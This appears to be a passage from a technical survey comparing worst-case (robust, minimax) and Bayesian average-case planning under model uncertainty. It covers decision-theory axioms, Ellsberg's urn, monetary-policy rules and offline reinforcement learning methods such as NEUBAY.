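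The method is still too cautious if $q$ never changes, because the machine returns to its working state every morning and the calculation treats each visit as a new draw from the distribution. With one fixed draw, the worst average value is $0.8\times8.47+0.2\times2.43\approx7.3$. Yu and Xu (2015) show in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* that the repeated-draw model gives a lower bound on the fixed-draw model, which is itself generally hard to solve. Assuming independent draws also brings back rectangularity, so the planner again ignores the link between the traveller's two legs.

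Yu and Xu extend the method to sets that do not overlap, which can describe a parameter likely to be either low or high but not in between. They also allow statements about means and variances. In simulations of machine replacement and path planning, their version did better than the plug-in, robust and original distributionally robust policies.

### An adversary who changes the prior once

Repeated draws are one example of a wider problem. Methods that let an adversary change the distribution at every step can use the Bellman equation, but the adversary's budget renews each time. Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control*, let the adversary change the prior $\mu$ only once, at the start. The new prior $\nu$ must stay within Kullback–Leibler divergence $\delta$ of $\mu$. If $Z_\pi(b)$ is the expected return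 of policy $\pi$ under parameter $b$, its worst-case average is

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu)\le\delta}\int Z_\pi\,d\nu\;=\;\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\delta-\lambda\ln\int e^{-Z_\pi(b)/\lambda}\,\mu(db)\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number, $\lambda$. The worst prior is the original density multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{-Z_\pi/\lambda}$, so it gives more weight to parameters under which the policy does badly. In the ten-round example with equal weights, $\delta=0.1$ lets the adversary lower the weight on $p=0.9$ to 28%, and the agent still tries the risky action. Above $\delta\approx0.35$, the agent always takes the safe action.

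Because the adversary acts only once, the Bellman equation no longer applies, so Blanchet and colleagues alternate between two steps. First, they estimate the best $\lambda$ for the current policy by simulation, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ sampled parameters. Then they hold $\lambda$ fixed and improve the policy by gradient steps. The combined problem is not convex, so the procedure may miss the best policy.

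In a linear control problem with a deliberately wrong prior, each controller was compared with one given the true parameter. The robust policies fell short by an average of 0.8 for $\delta=0.01$ and 1.3 for $\delta=0.10$, while the plug-in controller fell short by 3.6. Over 100 runs, the standard deviation was 1.3 for the robust policies and 13.0 for the plug-in controller. The smallest radius did best, and the comparison does not include an ordinary Bayesian controller, so much of the gain may come from averaging over the prior.

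A test on S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024 does include one. The table shows Sharpe ratios, which measure return above the risk-free rate per unit of volatility. Prior 1 was further off than prior 2.

| Method | Prior 1 | Prior 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Adversary at every step | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| Adversary changes the prior once | 0.82 | 1.15 |

The plug-in method, which uses no prior, scored 0.02. Each figure has a reported spread of about 0.3, so the advantage over the Bayesian method is uncertain for prior 1 and clearer for prior 2. The method that assumes an adversary acting at every step did worst. In a simulation where a stock's true average return changed over time, guarding against a single change of prior also came closer to the optimum than guarding against repeated changes, although neither the prior nor the adversary allowed for this drift.

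### Adding models to the family

None of these adversaries can help an agent whose prior excludes $p = 0.55$. A distribution with finite Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior cannot give probability to anything the prior excludes, so a larger $\delta$ only makes the agent more pessimistic about the models it already has. The direct fix is to enlarge the model family. If the agent puts a smooth prior on every $p$ from 0 to 1 and keeps sampling, its belief converges to 0.55.

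Chen and Myung (2020), in *Nonparametric Adaptive Bayesian Stochastic Control Under Model Uncertainty*, do the same for an unknown noise distribution. Their prior, a Dirichlet process, extends the Dirichlet distribution from a finite list of outcomes to the whole number line. It starts from a guess $P_0$ worth $c_0$ imaginary observations. After $t$ real observations $Z_1,\dots,Z_t$, the average distribution is

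$$\frac{c_0P_0+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\delta_{Z_s}}{c_0+t},$$

where $\delta_{Z_s}$ puts all its probability on the observed value. With a suitable $P_0$, the prior can come arbitrarily close to any noise distribution. The planner has to add this distribution to the state, so Chen and Myung approximate the value function with a statistical model fitted to sampled points. Their planner still assumes that it knows how the noise affects the system and, in the basic version, that the noise distribution stays the same.

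An agent can also permanently allow for misspecification. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) proposes a decision rule that does this with a parameter $\epsilon$, which is separate from the posterior and from the decision maker's attitude to uncertainty about the parameters. The agent therefore remains cautious even after the posterior has settled on one model, when an ordinary Bayesian would be most confident in a wrong family.

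### Robust guarantees can fail too

A robust guarantee holds only if the true model is in the uncertainty set. The owner who plans for $q\ge0.861$ expects the machine to be worth at least 6.4, but a machine with $q=0.8$ is worth only 4.6. Data do not fix this if the planner builds the set from the wrong model family. After 200 nights without a breakdown, the 95% confidence region for a constant $q$ is $q\ge0.985$, and the worst-case value is 28.9. If wear has since lowered the true survival chance to 0.9, the machine is worth only 8.5, but the robust owner still turns down an offer of 17, as would a Bayesian with the same model.

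Robust sets can include parameter values that some priors rule out. An interval from 0.2 to 0.9 contains 0.55, and a rectangular set also covers parameters that change over time within it. An L1 ball includes every nearby distribution over next states, whether or not it belongs to a convenient family. But a confidence region accounts only for the error that comes from limited data. A planner who wants protection against unmodelled wear has to enlarge the region, and its formula does not give the amount.

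## Arguments for worst-case and average-case criteria

A planner must justify either trusting one prior, to average over models, or ignoring how likely the worst model is, to guard against it. Statisticians and economists have mostly looked for such justifications by asking which principles of consistent choice each criterion satisfies.

### Wald's minimax rule

Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, applied the theory of two-player games to statistics. A minimax rule for turning data into decisions minimizes the largest expected loss over all parameter values. With returns in place of losses, this is the max–min criterion of robust planning. Wald proved that minimax rules exist under fairly weak conditions.

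A Bayes-optimal policy is also minimax, meaning that it has the best worst case, if its return under every parameter value is at least its average return under the prior. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University call such a prior least favourable. A policy with a better worst case would have a return above the first policy's average under every parameter value, so its own average would be higher and the first policy could not be Bayes-optimal.

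In the ten-round example, a Bayesian who is certain that $p=0.2$ always plays safe and earns 5. That policy also earns 5 if $p=0.9$, so it meets the condition. The worst-case planner therefore acts exactly like someone who is sure that the risky action is bad. A Bayesian who gives $p=0.9$ a prior probability of up to about 11% behaves the same way.

A least favourable prior does not always exist. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) gives sufficient conditions: the set of priors is compact, the agent may randomise, and expected loss varies regularly enough with the prior and the decision rule. Games with finitely many models, actions and rounds meet these conditions. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that in general the equivalence can fail. For example, suppose the task is to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from ten observations, and the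 mean could be any number. The sample average is minimax, with an expected squared error of 0.1. The Bayesian's expected squared error is 0.091 under a normal prior with standard deviation 1, and 0.0999 with standard deviation 10. It gets closer to 0.1 as the prior widens, but no prior makes it reach 0.1.

Critics of minimax can use the equivalence against it, because it implies that the planner acts on a belief that no evidence supports. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, derives the least favourable prior for estimating a success rate from $n$ trials under squared-error loss. This prior has the same effect as adding $\sqrt n/2$ imaginary successes and $\sqrt n/2$ imaginary failures to the data, which is five of each for 100 trials and fifty of each for 10,000. A genuine belief about the success rate would not depend on how many trials someone plans to run. The resulting estimate also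 has a lower expected squared error than the observed frequency only when the true success rate is near the middle of the range, between about 0.29 and 0.71 for 100 trials.

A defender of minimax planning can answer that the prior is a by-product of the calculation, not a belief the planner holds, and that the guarantee is valid whatever the true success rate. But this does not explain why the guarantee should matter more than performance in likelier cases.

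### Savage's axioms and Ellsberg's urn

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) tried to derive probabilities from choices. If a person would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, the person treats the first event as more likely. The derivation works only if the person's choices satisfy Savage's axioms. One axiom requires a complete and consistent ranking of all options. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two options pay the same amount when some event occurs, changing that amount does not change the choice between them. The choice affects the payoff only if the event does not occur, and in that case the common amount is not paid.

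Someone who obeys all the axioms acts as if they were maximising average utility under a single probability distribution. Savage later counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. However, the axioms require beliefs to be consistent but not accurate. The agent in the ten-round example that starts with a 5% weight on $p=0.9$ and never tries the risky action obeys all of them.

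Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, tested them with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet pays \$100 if one of its colours comes up:

| Bet | Possible chance of winning | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | \$33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | \$0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | \$33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | \$67 |

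People often prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with \$100 added for yellow, so these choices violate the sure-thing principle. No probabilities are consistent with both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite.

Many people, including Savage, kept their choices after Ellsberg pointed out the conflict. Their choices are consistent with comparing each bet's lowest expected payoff over the possible contents of the urn, as a robust planner does. Comparing only the worst payoffs would not explain the choices, because the worst payoff is zero for all four bets.

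A rule isn't necessarily wrong because thoughtful people break it. The statistician Howard Raiffa was tempted by the same choices but felt guilty about them and went back to his analysis. In another of Ellsberg's examples, people prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they bet on. But someone who chooses the colour by tossing a coin has a 50% chance of winning from either urn, so they have no reason to pay extra for the known one. Randomising doesn't help in the ten-round example, where any policy that sometimes takes the risky action earns less than 5 when $p=0.2$.

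### The lowest average over several priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, replaced Savage's demands with weaker ones that allow Ellsberg's choices. They keep a complete ranking, continuity, and the rule that an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Two axioms are less familiar:

- Certainty independence: if a person prefers $f$ to $g$, mixing both in the same proportion with an option whose outcome does not depend on the unknown state leaves the preference unchanged. The standard axiom requires this for mixtures with any option.
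- Uncertainty aversion: if $f$ and $g$ are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

A bet on red and a bet on black from the unknown urn may be equally good, but a person may strictly prefer to choose between them by tossing a fair coin, because the chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains. Mixing a bet with a constant option does not hedge against the uncertainty in this way.

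Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ and some closed, convex set $C$ of priors represent them, with each option $f$ ranked by

$$\min_{\nu\in C}\int u(f)\,d\nu.$$

If the person is not indifferent between all options, their choices uniquely determine the set of priors $C$. The criterion is to plan for the worst prior in $C$. It also gives Wald's rule a foundation in preferences if $C$ contains every distribution that the statistician considers possible.

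The theorem's axioms permit worst-case planning but do not require it, because a Bayesian whose $C$ contains a single prior also satisfies all of them. The axioms also do not imply that $C$ should be a 95% confidence region or any other set built from data.

Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, objects that a person who values bets by their lowest expected payoff can agree to a series of trades that loses money for certain. Suppose the person owns three tickets on Ellsberg's urn, one for each colour, each paying \$100 if its colour is drawn. Together they are worth exactly \$100. Taken separately, the red ticket has a lowest expected payoff of \$33 and the other two have \$0. The person would therefore sell them one at a time for \$34, \$1 and \$1, and lose \$64 whichever colour is drawn.

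Sims states that the loss depends on judging each sale in isolation. A person who considers all three tickets together sees that the tickets pay \$100 in total and refuses. In sequential problems, considering the choices together means planning the whole course of action at once, and the difficulty is then sticking to the plan.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) give an example with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. The agent thinks between 15 and 45 are blue. Before the draw, a bet on "blue or green" wins with probability 2/3, while the probability of winning on "red or green" could be as low as 1/2, so the agent plans to take "blue or green".

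The agent then learns that the ball is not green. The lowest probability that a bet on blue wins is now 15/45, or 0.33, and the lowest for a bet on red is 30/75, or 0.40, so the agent wants to switch to red. If the ball had been green, both bets would have won. The agent therefore makes its plan knowing that it will later either prefer the alternative or be indifferent.

Dynamic consistency, as economists call time consistency, rules this out. An agent with one prior who updates it by Bayes' rule is always consistent, which is one of the better arguments for a single prior. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent who satisfies suitably adapted versions of the Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms at every stage is consistent exactly when the set of priors is rectangular and the agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule. So rectangularity, which earlier made the robust Bellman equation work, can also be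 justified by axioms about choice.

To make the set rectangular, the agent has to combine every allowed probability of "not green" with every allowed probability of red given "not green". The first ranges from 1/2 to 5/6 and the second from 0.40 to 0.67. The enlarged set therefore includes probabilities of red from 0.20 to 0.56, even though the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The worst-case probability of "blue or green" falls from 0.67 to 0.44, while that of "red or green" stays at 0.50. The agent now chooses "red or green" at the start and keeps to it, but has to give up its sensible first choice of "blue or green" to do so.

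Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic in this example. They argue that it is natural when the agent's doubts concern each next step, as with a random walk whose chance of moving up may lie anywhere in an interval at every step. The original set in the urn example has to be enlarged because of the order in which information arrives. It would already be rectangular if the agent first learned whether the ball was red.

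A planner who can commit to a policy, for instance by programming it into a device, can keep the smaller set and ignore later temptations to switch. Without commitment, planning backwards also restricts the planner's attitude to ambiguity. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that, under a standard monotonicity assumption, recursive evaluation forces an agent's aversion to ambiguity to stay the same when every outcome improves by the same amount of utility. This rules out agents that become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off.

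### Minimax regret

Savage suggested another criterion, which is to minimise the largest regret, meaning the shortfall from the best policy for the true model. In the ten-round example, an agent who knows $p$ earns 5 if $p=0.2$ and 9 if $p=0.9$:

| Policy | Regret if $p=0.2$ | Regret if $p=0.9$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Always risky | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Try once, then decide | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
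| Bayes-optimal for equal weights | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Always playing safe has the best worst-case return but the worst regret. Regret counts a missed opportunity as a loss, so it gives the agent a reason to experiment. The Bayes-optimal policy for equal weights also comes close to the lowest possible maximum regret. Its average regret under equal weights is 0.44, no policy has a lower average, and each policy's maximum regret is at least its average. The lowest achievable maximum is therefore between 0.44 and 0.48.

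The least favourable prior also differs between worst-case return and regret. For worst-case return, it could put all its weight on $p=0.2$, but an agent certain of $p=0.2$ would have no regret. The least favourable prior for regret gives $p=0.9$ a weight between about 11% and 50%, so the agent has something to learn. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) proves a similar result for decisions about how much data to collect. The minimax-regret strategy in that setting is Bayes-optimal for a prior that is symmetric around zero effect but doesn't put all its weight on zero.

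The main objection to minimising the largest regret is that an option's regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the agent must either always take the safe action or always take the risky one. The largest regret is 4 for safe and 3 for risky, so the agent chooses risky. Now add a contract that pays 7 if $p=0.2$ and nothing if $p=0.9$. The best possible return for $p=0.2$ rises to 7, and the largest regrets become 4 for safe, 5 for risky and 9 for the contract. The agent switches from risky to safe because of an option that it doesn't take. Ellsberg notes that a person who minimises regret obeys the sure-thing principle but has no complete ranking of options.

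One reply is that the menu should matter, because a missed opportunity is a real loss only if the opportunity existed. This is reasonable when the menu is fixed, as in most MDPs, but less convincing if someone can manipulate the choice by adding options.

### Robust control in economics

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control to economic decisions. Their decision maker has a reference model but does not fully trust it, and so prepares for the worst model in a set of models within a limited Kullback–Leibler divergence of it. The limit applies to the whole future, so the set is not rectangular. Hansen and Sargent update the set in a way that ensures the decision maker carries out the plan chosen at the start.

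Epstein and Schneider point out that, as a side effect, two savers with the same wealth and the same future prices may choose differently because they would have faced different prices in an event that did not occur. They also note that a Bayesian whose prior is the worst-case model would choose the same plan, so an observer cannot tell from the plan alone which criterion produced it.

Sims criticised economists in this research for confusing describing behaviour with recommending it. Worst-case preferences may describe a consumer who buys a washing machine in a hurry, but a central bank has time to examine its beliefs. Sims regarded minimax as a "shortcut" for finding a prior worth considering, and thought the bank should discard that prior if it makes no sense.

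Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, computed a minimax policy for four models used at the European Central Bank and found that it reduced expected performance only moderately. They then worked out which priors would justify the policy, and these put heavy weight on one of the four models.

Sims also objected that the three studies he discussed guarded against small errors in a model's coefficients while taking far more important assumptions for granted. Nobody knew whether inflation affects output in the long run or how easily an economy could fall into a deflationary spiral, but none of the studies treated these questions as uncertain. Two used a model with a long-run trade-off between inflation and output, and the third used a model without one. All three ignored the zero lower limit on interest rates, which can leave a central bank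 unable to stop prices from falling. The criticism of these studies is fair, but it is not an argument for averaging, because a prior can omit the same possibilities.

### Bayesian and minimax interest-rate rules

Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, compared the two criteria on a small model of the US economy. One equation relates inflation to its past values and to the output gap, the difference between actual and potential output. The other relates the output gap to interest rates. The central bank follows a fixed rule

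$$i_t=g_\pi\,\bar\pi_t+g_y\,y_t,$$

where $i_t$ is the interest rate, $\bar\pi_t$ average inflation over four quarters and $y_t$ the output gap, all measured from their usual levels.

They began by warning about unstructured uncertainty, in which model errors can take any form and are limited only in overall size. Using slightly different timing and a different loss, they computed the rule that guards against such errors. This "extremely robust" rule had responses of 3.10 to inflation and 1.41 to output. It destabilised the economy for parameter errors small enough to lie within a 20% confidence region. A version of the Taylor rule, with responses of 1.5 and 0.5, kept the economy stable throughout a 60% region. The robust calculation treated errors as outside shocks, but if the effect of interest rates is uncertain, a rule that moves rates sharply makes the error larger.

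Onatski and Williams then estimated the model's errors from data, including wrong coefficients, missing lags, correlated shocks and inaccurate early statistics. For the Bayesian rules, they sampled from a posterior over these errors and minimised average loss, capping the loss so that unstable cases did not make every average infinite. For the minimax rules, they used the same samples to build a set of possible errors. At each frequency of economic fluctuation, they drew a circle around half the sampled values for each type of error and allowed any combination within the circles.

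They used both a diffuse prior and an informative one, under which the Taylor rule kept the economy stable in about 90% of draws. With the diffuse prior, every rule they considered could lead to instability in the worst case, so minimax gave no useful advice. The minimax rows below use the informative prior:

| Method | Fluctuations included | Response to inflation | Response to output gap | Loss |
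|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model uncertainty | All | 2.10 | 1.20 | 27.4 |
| Bayesian, diffuse prior | All | 1.52 | 0.25 | 35.7 |
| Bayesian, informative prior | All | 2.73 | 1.18 | 29.6 |
| Minimax | All | 2.00 | 1.00 | 79.1 |
| Bayesian, informative prior | Business cycle only | 2.64 | 1.08 | 26.3 |
| Minimax | Business cycle only | 1.50 | 0.50 | 27.9 |

The losses are averages for the Bayesian rules and upper bounds on the worst case for the minimax rules, so only the responses are directly comparable. Changing the prior altered the Bayesian rule more than switching from the Bayesian to the minimax criterion did. Neither criterion always produced stronger or always produced weaker responses than the rule without model uncertainty.

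The minimax rule was much more sensitive than the Bayesian rule to which fluctuations the analysis included. Its worst cases were very slow movements in inflation, which the model was not designed to describe. When Onatski and Williams considered only cycles of 6 to 32 quarters, the minimax rule became the Taylor rule. The Bayesian rule hardly changed, because it already gave the slow movements little weight.

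The criteria differed most when only the coefficients and lags were uncertain and the prior was diffuse. Most of the plausible errors made the economy easier to control, so the best Bayesian rule had an average loss of 25.9, lower than the loss without uncertainty. But at least one economy in the set was unstable under each rule, so the worst-case loss was always infinite.

Some of that pessimism came from how Onatski and Williams built the set. Allowing any combination within the circles ignores correlations between the errors, and they acknowledge that this may greatly exaggerate the uncertainty. The worst-case model lay far outside the middle half of the posterior. But the Bayesian results also rest on untested assumptions. Both methods assume that inflation has no long-run effect on output, an assumption Sims considered among the most important.

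## Comparisons in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning tests the two criteria more directly. An agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset, such as treatment records or a log of a robot's movements, and cannot try anything in the real system until training ends. If the dataset has no example of an action in some state, the agent's uncertainty about the action's effects there is entirely parameter uncertainty. Many models fit the data equally well but predict different effects for that action, so the policy depends on how the agent handles those differences.

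Plug-in planning does badly here, because a fitted neural network greatly overrates some untried actions and the policy picks exactly those.

### Penalties as worst-case planning

Most offline methods steer the policy away from actions that the dataset covers poorly. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) relates the common ways of doing this to robust MDPs.

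Some methods consider only actions from the dataset when they estimate future value. This is equivalent to worst-case planning with an uncertainty set in which every model matches the observed frequencies, but rewards from an untried action onward can take any value between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. In the worst model, all of those rewards are $-r_{\max}$, so an untried action is worth $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the lowest value possible. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is −100.

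Other methods train an adversarial model. RAMBO, an algorithm by Rigter and coauthors, repeatedly updates the model to make the current policy perform badly, while still requiring the model to fit the data.

A third group subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward, replacing $\hat r$ with $\hat r-\lambda U(s,a)$. Here $U$ measures how much several models trained on the same data disagree, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. The link to robustness comes from a softer worst case, in which the adversary may choose any distribution over next states but pays $\alpha$ per unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. If $V$ is the value of the next state, the adversary can reduce its expected value to

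$$-\alpha\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{-V/\alpha}\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb E[V]-\frac{\operatorname{Var}[V]}{2\alpha}.$$

For the machine that might be good, worn or broken tomorrow, the expected value is 19.5 and the variance is 52. With $\alpha=20$, the exact soft worst case is 17.9 and the approximation gives 18.2.

The formula only loosely matches the penalties used in practice. Its variance comes from randomness within the reference model, while many penalties use disagreement between models, which mostly reflects missing data. A penalised agent is cautious in roughly the same way as a robust planner, but it does not solve a robust MDP exactly.

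### Policies that adapt after deployment

A Bayesian agent averages over the models that fit the data. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) brought this objective to offline learning in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*. They treat the problem as a Bayes-adaptive MDP that starts from the posterior given the dataset, and prove that the best memoryless policy can perform much worse than one that adapts.

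One of their examples is a room with four doors, three of them locked. A picture shows which door is open, but the agent learned to read such pictures from a limited dataset and misreads some. If it follows a deterministic memoryless policy and picks a locked door, it stays in the same state, so it tries the same door for the rest of the episode. More caution during training doesn't help. A random policy would eventually get out, but an agent with memory can get out sooner by ruling out each door that fails.

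Ghosh and colleagues tested this with real photographs. Their algorithm, APE-V, keeps an ensemble of value functions instead of models and, after each step, reduces the weight of those that predicted badly. It often found the open door even when only one value function was correct for the picture. It also learned to save walking by trying nearby doors first, instead of trying doors strictly in order of likelihood.

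The gains elsewhere were smaller. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new ones and a cautious version solved 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. After training on 200 mazes, they solved 31% and 23%. On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, Ghosh and colleagues called the improvement "relatively minor" and suggested that the data was rarely consistent with several distinct hypotheses. APE-V also used a cautious method to train its value functions on D4RL, so those results do not show how it performs without caution.

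### One untried arm

Ni and colleagues removed the caution in a problem with two actions, or arms. The dataset contained 1,000 pulls of arm A, which pays 1 with probability 0.5, and none of arm B. They trained an ensemble of networks to predict the rewards, and the predictions differed about ten times as much for B as for A. They then ran each agent for 100 rounds, with B's success rate set to various values from 0.01 to 0.99.

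With a large enough penalty, the agent always pulled A and earned about 0.5 per round. The Bayesian agent tried B for a while and then settled on the arm that looked better. It earned slightly less than the penalised agent when B was worse and clearly more when B was better. For example, if B never succeeds, trying it ten times loses 5 of the 50 successes expected from A, but if B always succeeds, choosing it can add as many as 50.

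This result depends on the networks' predictions for B. The networks had no data on B, so their predictions came from their random starting weights and the way they generalise. The predictions happened to fall on both sides of 0.5. If they had all been well below 0.5, the Bayesian agent would have had no reason to try B, like the agent with the pessimistic prior in the ten-round example.

### Coverage ratios

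To explain when averaging helps, Ni and colleagues compare a model's errors where a policy would go with its errors on the dataset. For a policy $\pi$ and a candidate model $m$, let $e_m(s,a)$ be the total variation distance between the predictions of $m$ and the true model. The coverage ratio is

$$C(\pi,m)=\frac{\text{average of }e_m^2\text{ over the states and actions that }\pi\text{ visits in }m}{\text{average of }e_m^2\text{ over the dataset}}.$$

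A high ratio means the dataset contains little information about the errors that matter to the policy. The robust version uses the highest ratio of any model in the uncertainty set. The Bayesian version averages the numerator and the denominator separately over the posterior, then divides, so it can't exceed the highest ratio among the models in the posterior's support.

Suppose the posterior gives 90% probability to a model with a squared error of 0.01 everywhere, and 10% to a model with no error on the dataset but an average squared error of 0.04 where the policy goes. The second model's ratio is infinite, so the robust ratio is too. The Bayesian ratio is $0.013/0.009$, or about 1.4.

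The theorem says that one can construct a dataset, a set of models and a posterior for which, with a certain positive probability, the Bayes-optimal policy earns more in the true system than the robust one by at least

$$\frac{8r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta_0)}{|D|}}\;\Big(\sqrt{C_{\text{robust}}}-\sqrt{C_{\text{Bayes}}}\Big).$$

Here $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of models, $|D|$ is the size of the dataset and $\delta_0$ is the probability in question. $C_{\text{robust}}$ is the robust ratio of the robust policy, and $C_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the larger of the Bayesian ratios of the Bayes-optimal policy and the truly best policy. The proof first uses a version of the simulation lemma to bound how far the Bayes-optimal policy can fall short. It then gives a two-armed example in which the robust policy falls short by more, because the dataset contains too few pulls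 of one arm to determine reliably whether that arm is better.

This is an existence result, and the example is extreme. For $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of 0 or 1, the proof requires a difference between the arms so large that a probability would exceed one unless the dataset had at least 70 billion observations. The benchmark datasets have at most about two million. The two-armed argument also applies to any fixed choice between the arms based on the data, so it would equally limit a Bayesian policy that could not learn after deployment.

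### How NEUBAY works

Ni and colleagues built an algorithm, NEUBAY, to apply the Bayesian objective to simulated robots:

1. Train 128 neural networks on the dataset to predict the next state and reward, and keep the 100 that do best on held-out data. Treat these as equally likely models.
2. Pick a point in a real trajectory from the dataset, along with everything that happened before it. Choose one model and simulate the current policy in it from there.
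3. Stop the simulation when the models disagree about the next step more than they do anywhere in the dataset, or when the episode ends.
4. Use a mixture of real and simulated data to train a policy and a value function, both of them recurrent networks.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the improved policy.

Each simulation uses one model throughout, so the policy can learn to identify it. Many earlier methods choose a model at random at every step, which treats uncertainty about a fixed model as new randomness at each step, as planning with the mean model does.

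Long simulations replace the penalty as the protection against inflated values. After $H$ simulated steps, the algorithm estimates the value of an action as

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{j+1}+\gamma^H\hat Q,$$

where $\hat Q$ is the value function's estimate for everything that follows. The large errors are mostly in $\hat Q$. With $\gamma=0.99$, ten simulated steps still leave 90% of any error in $\hat Q$, while 256 steps leave less than 8%.

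The model's errors can grow over successive prediction steps. To limit this, the networks use layer normalisation, which rescales their internal signals to a fixed size at each layer and so caps how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without it, the worst prediction errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests.

### Results on 33 datasets

The benchmarks cover simulated robots that run, hop or walk (D4RL and NeoRL), a robotic hand that handles objects (Adroit), and a four-legged robot that navigates a maze (AntMaze). A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert policy.

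| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 35.2 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had a lower average score than the best cautious method on all four benchmarks, though the gap was small on D4RL locomotion. It set a new best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of these improvements were statistically significant. On one walking dataset, it raised the best score from 95.5 to 106.4.

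NEUBAY's performance depended on the data. Ni and colleagues counted it among the best methods when its score was not significantly below the top one. It met this standard on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets that covered a moderate range of behaviour, and 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets that covered a narrow range. The first two results fit the two-armed test, since an agent has more to gain from untried actions when the recorded ones are poor.

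A method with a high average score can also vary widely between training runs. On the walking dataset above, NEUBAY's score of 106.4 had a standard deviation of 23.0 over six runs, while the previous best method's was 0.4. Someone who can deploy only one trained policy might prefer the lower but more predictable score.

### Penalties, memory and rollout length

Algorithms differ in many ways besides caution, so the most informative tests change one part of NEUBAY at a time. The Adroit and AntMaze averages here exclude tasks on which NEUBAY scored close to zero.

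| Version | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| Small penalty ($\lambda=0.04$) | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| Large penalty ($\lambda=5$) | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| No memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |
| Short simulations | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

A small penalty made almost no difference to the average D4RL score, and a large one clearly lowered it. This comparison somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for it. No single penalty worked best on every dataset, but penalties helped a lot on some. On one hopping dataset with narrow coverage, a penalty of 0.2 raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, close to the best cautious method's 110.8. On a hand dataset from human demonstrations, a penalty of 1 raised it from 20.8 to 35.9.

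In the mazes, another cautious method did far better than NEUBAY, but adding penalties to NEUBAY made it worse, so a lack of caution doesn't explain its poor results. The robot gets a reward only at the goal, and it often stayed near the start or ran into walls. Ni and colleagues blame weak exploration and the difficulty of modelling a robot that keeps touching things.

Memory was essential in the mazes but made little difference in most locomotion tasks, and the NeoRL average was slightly higher without it. This is probably because the robot's current state often contains enough information about which model it is in. The locomotion scores, which come from 21 of the 33 datasets, are therefore better evidence about training without a penalty than about the value of learning after deployment.

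Rollout length mattered most outside the mazes. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th-percentile rollout lasted 64 to 512 steps, compared with the 1 to 20 steps typical of earlier methods. When a stricter stopping rule cut rollouts to roughly 1 to 10 steps, the value estimates became badly inflated and scores fell to near zero on 16 datasets. Earlier methods had worked with short rollouts because they used penalties that kept value estimates down.

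### Combining a posterior with caution

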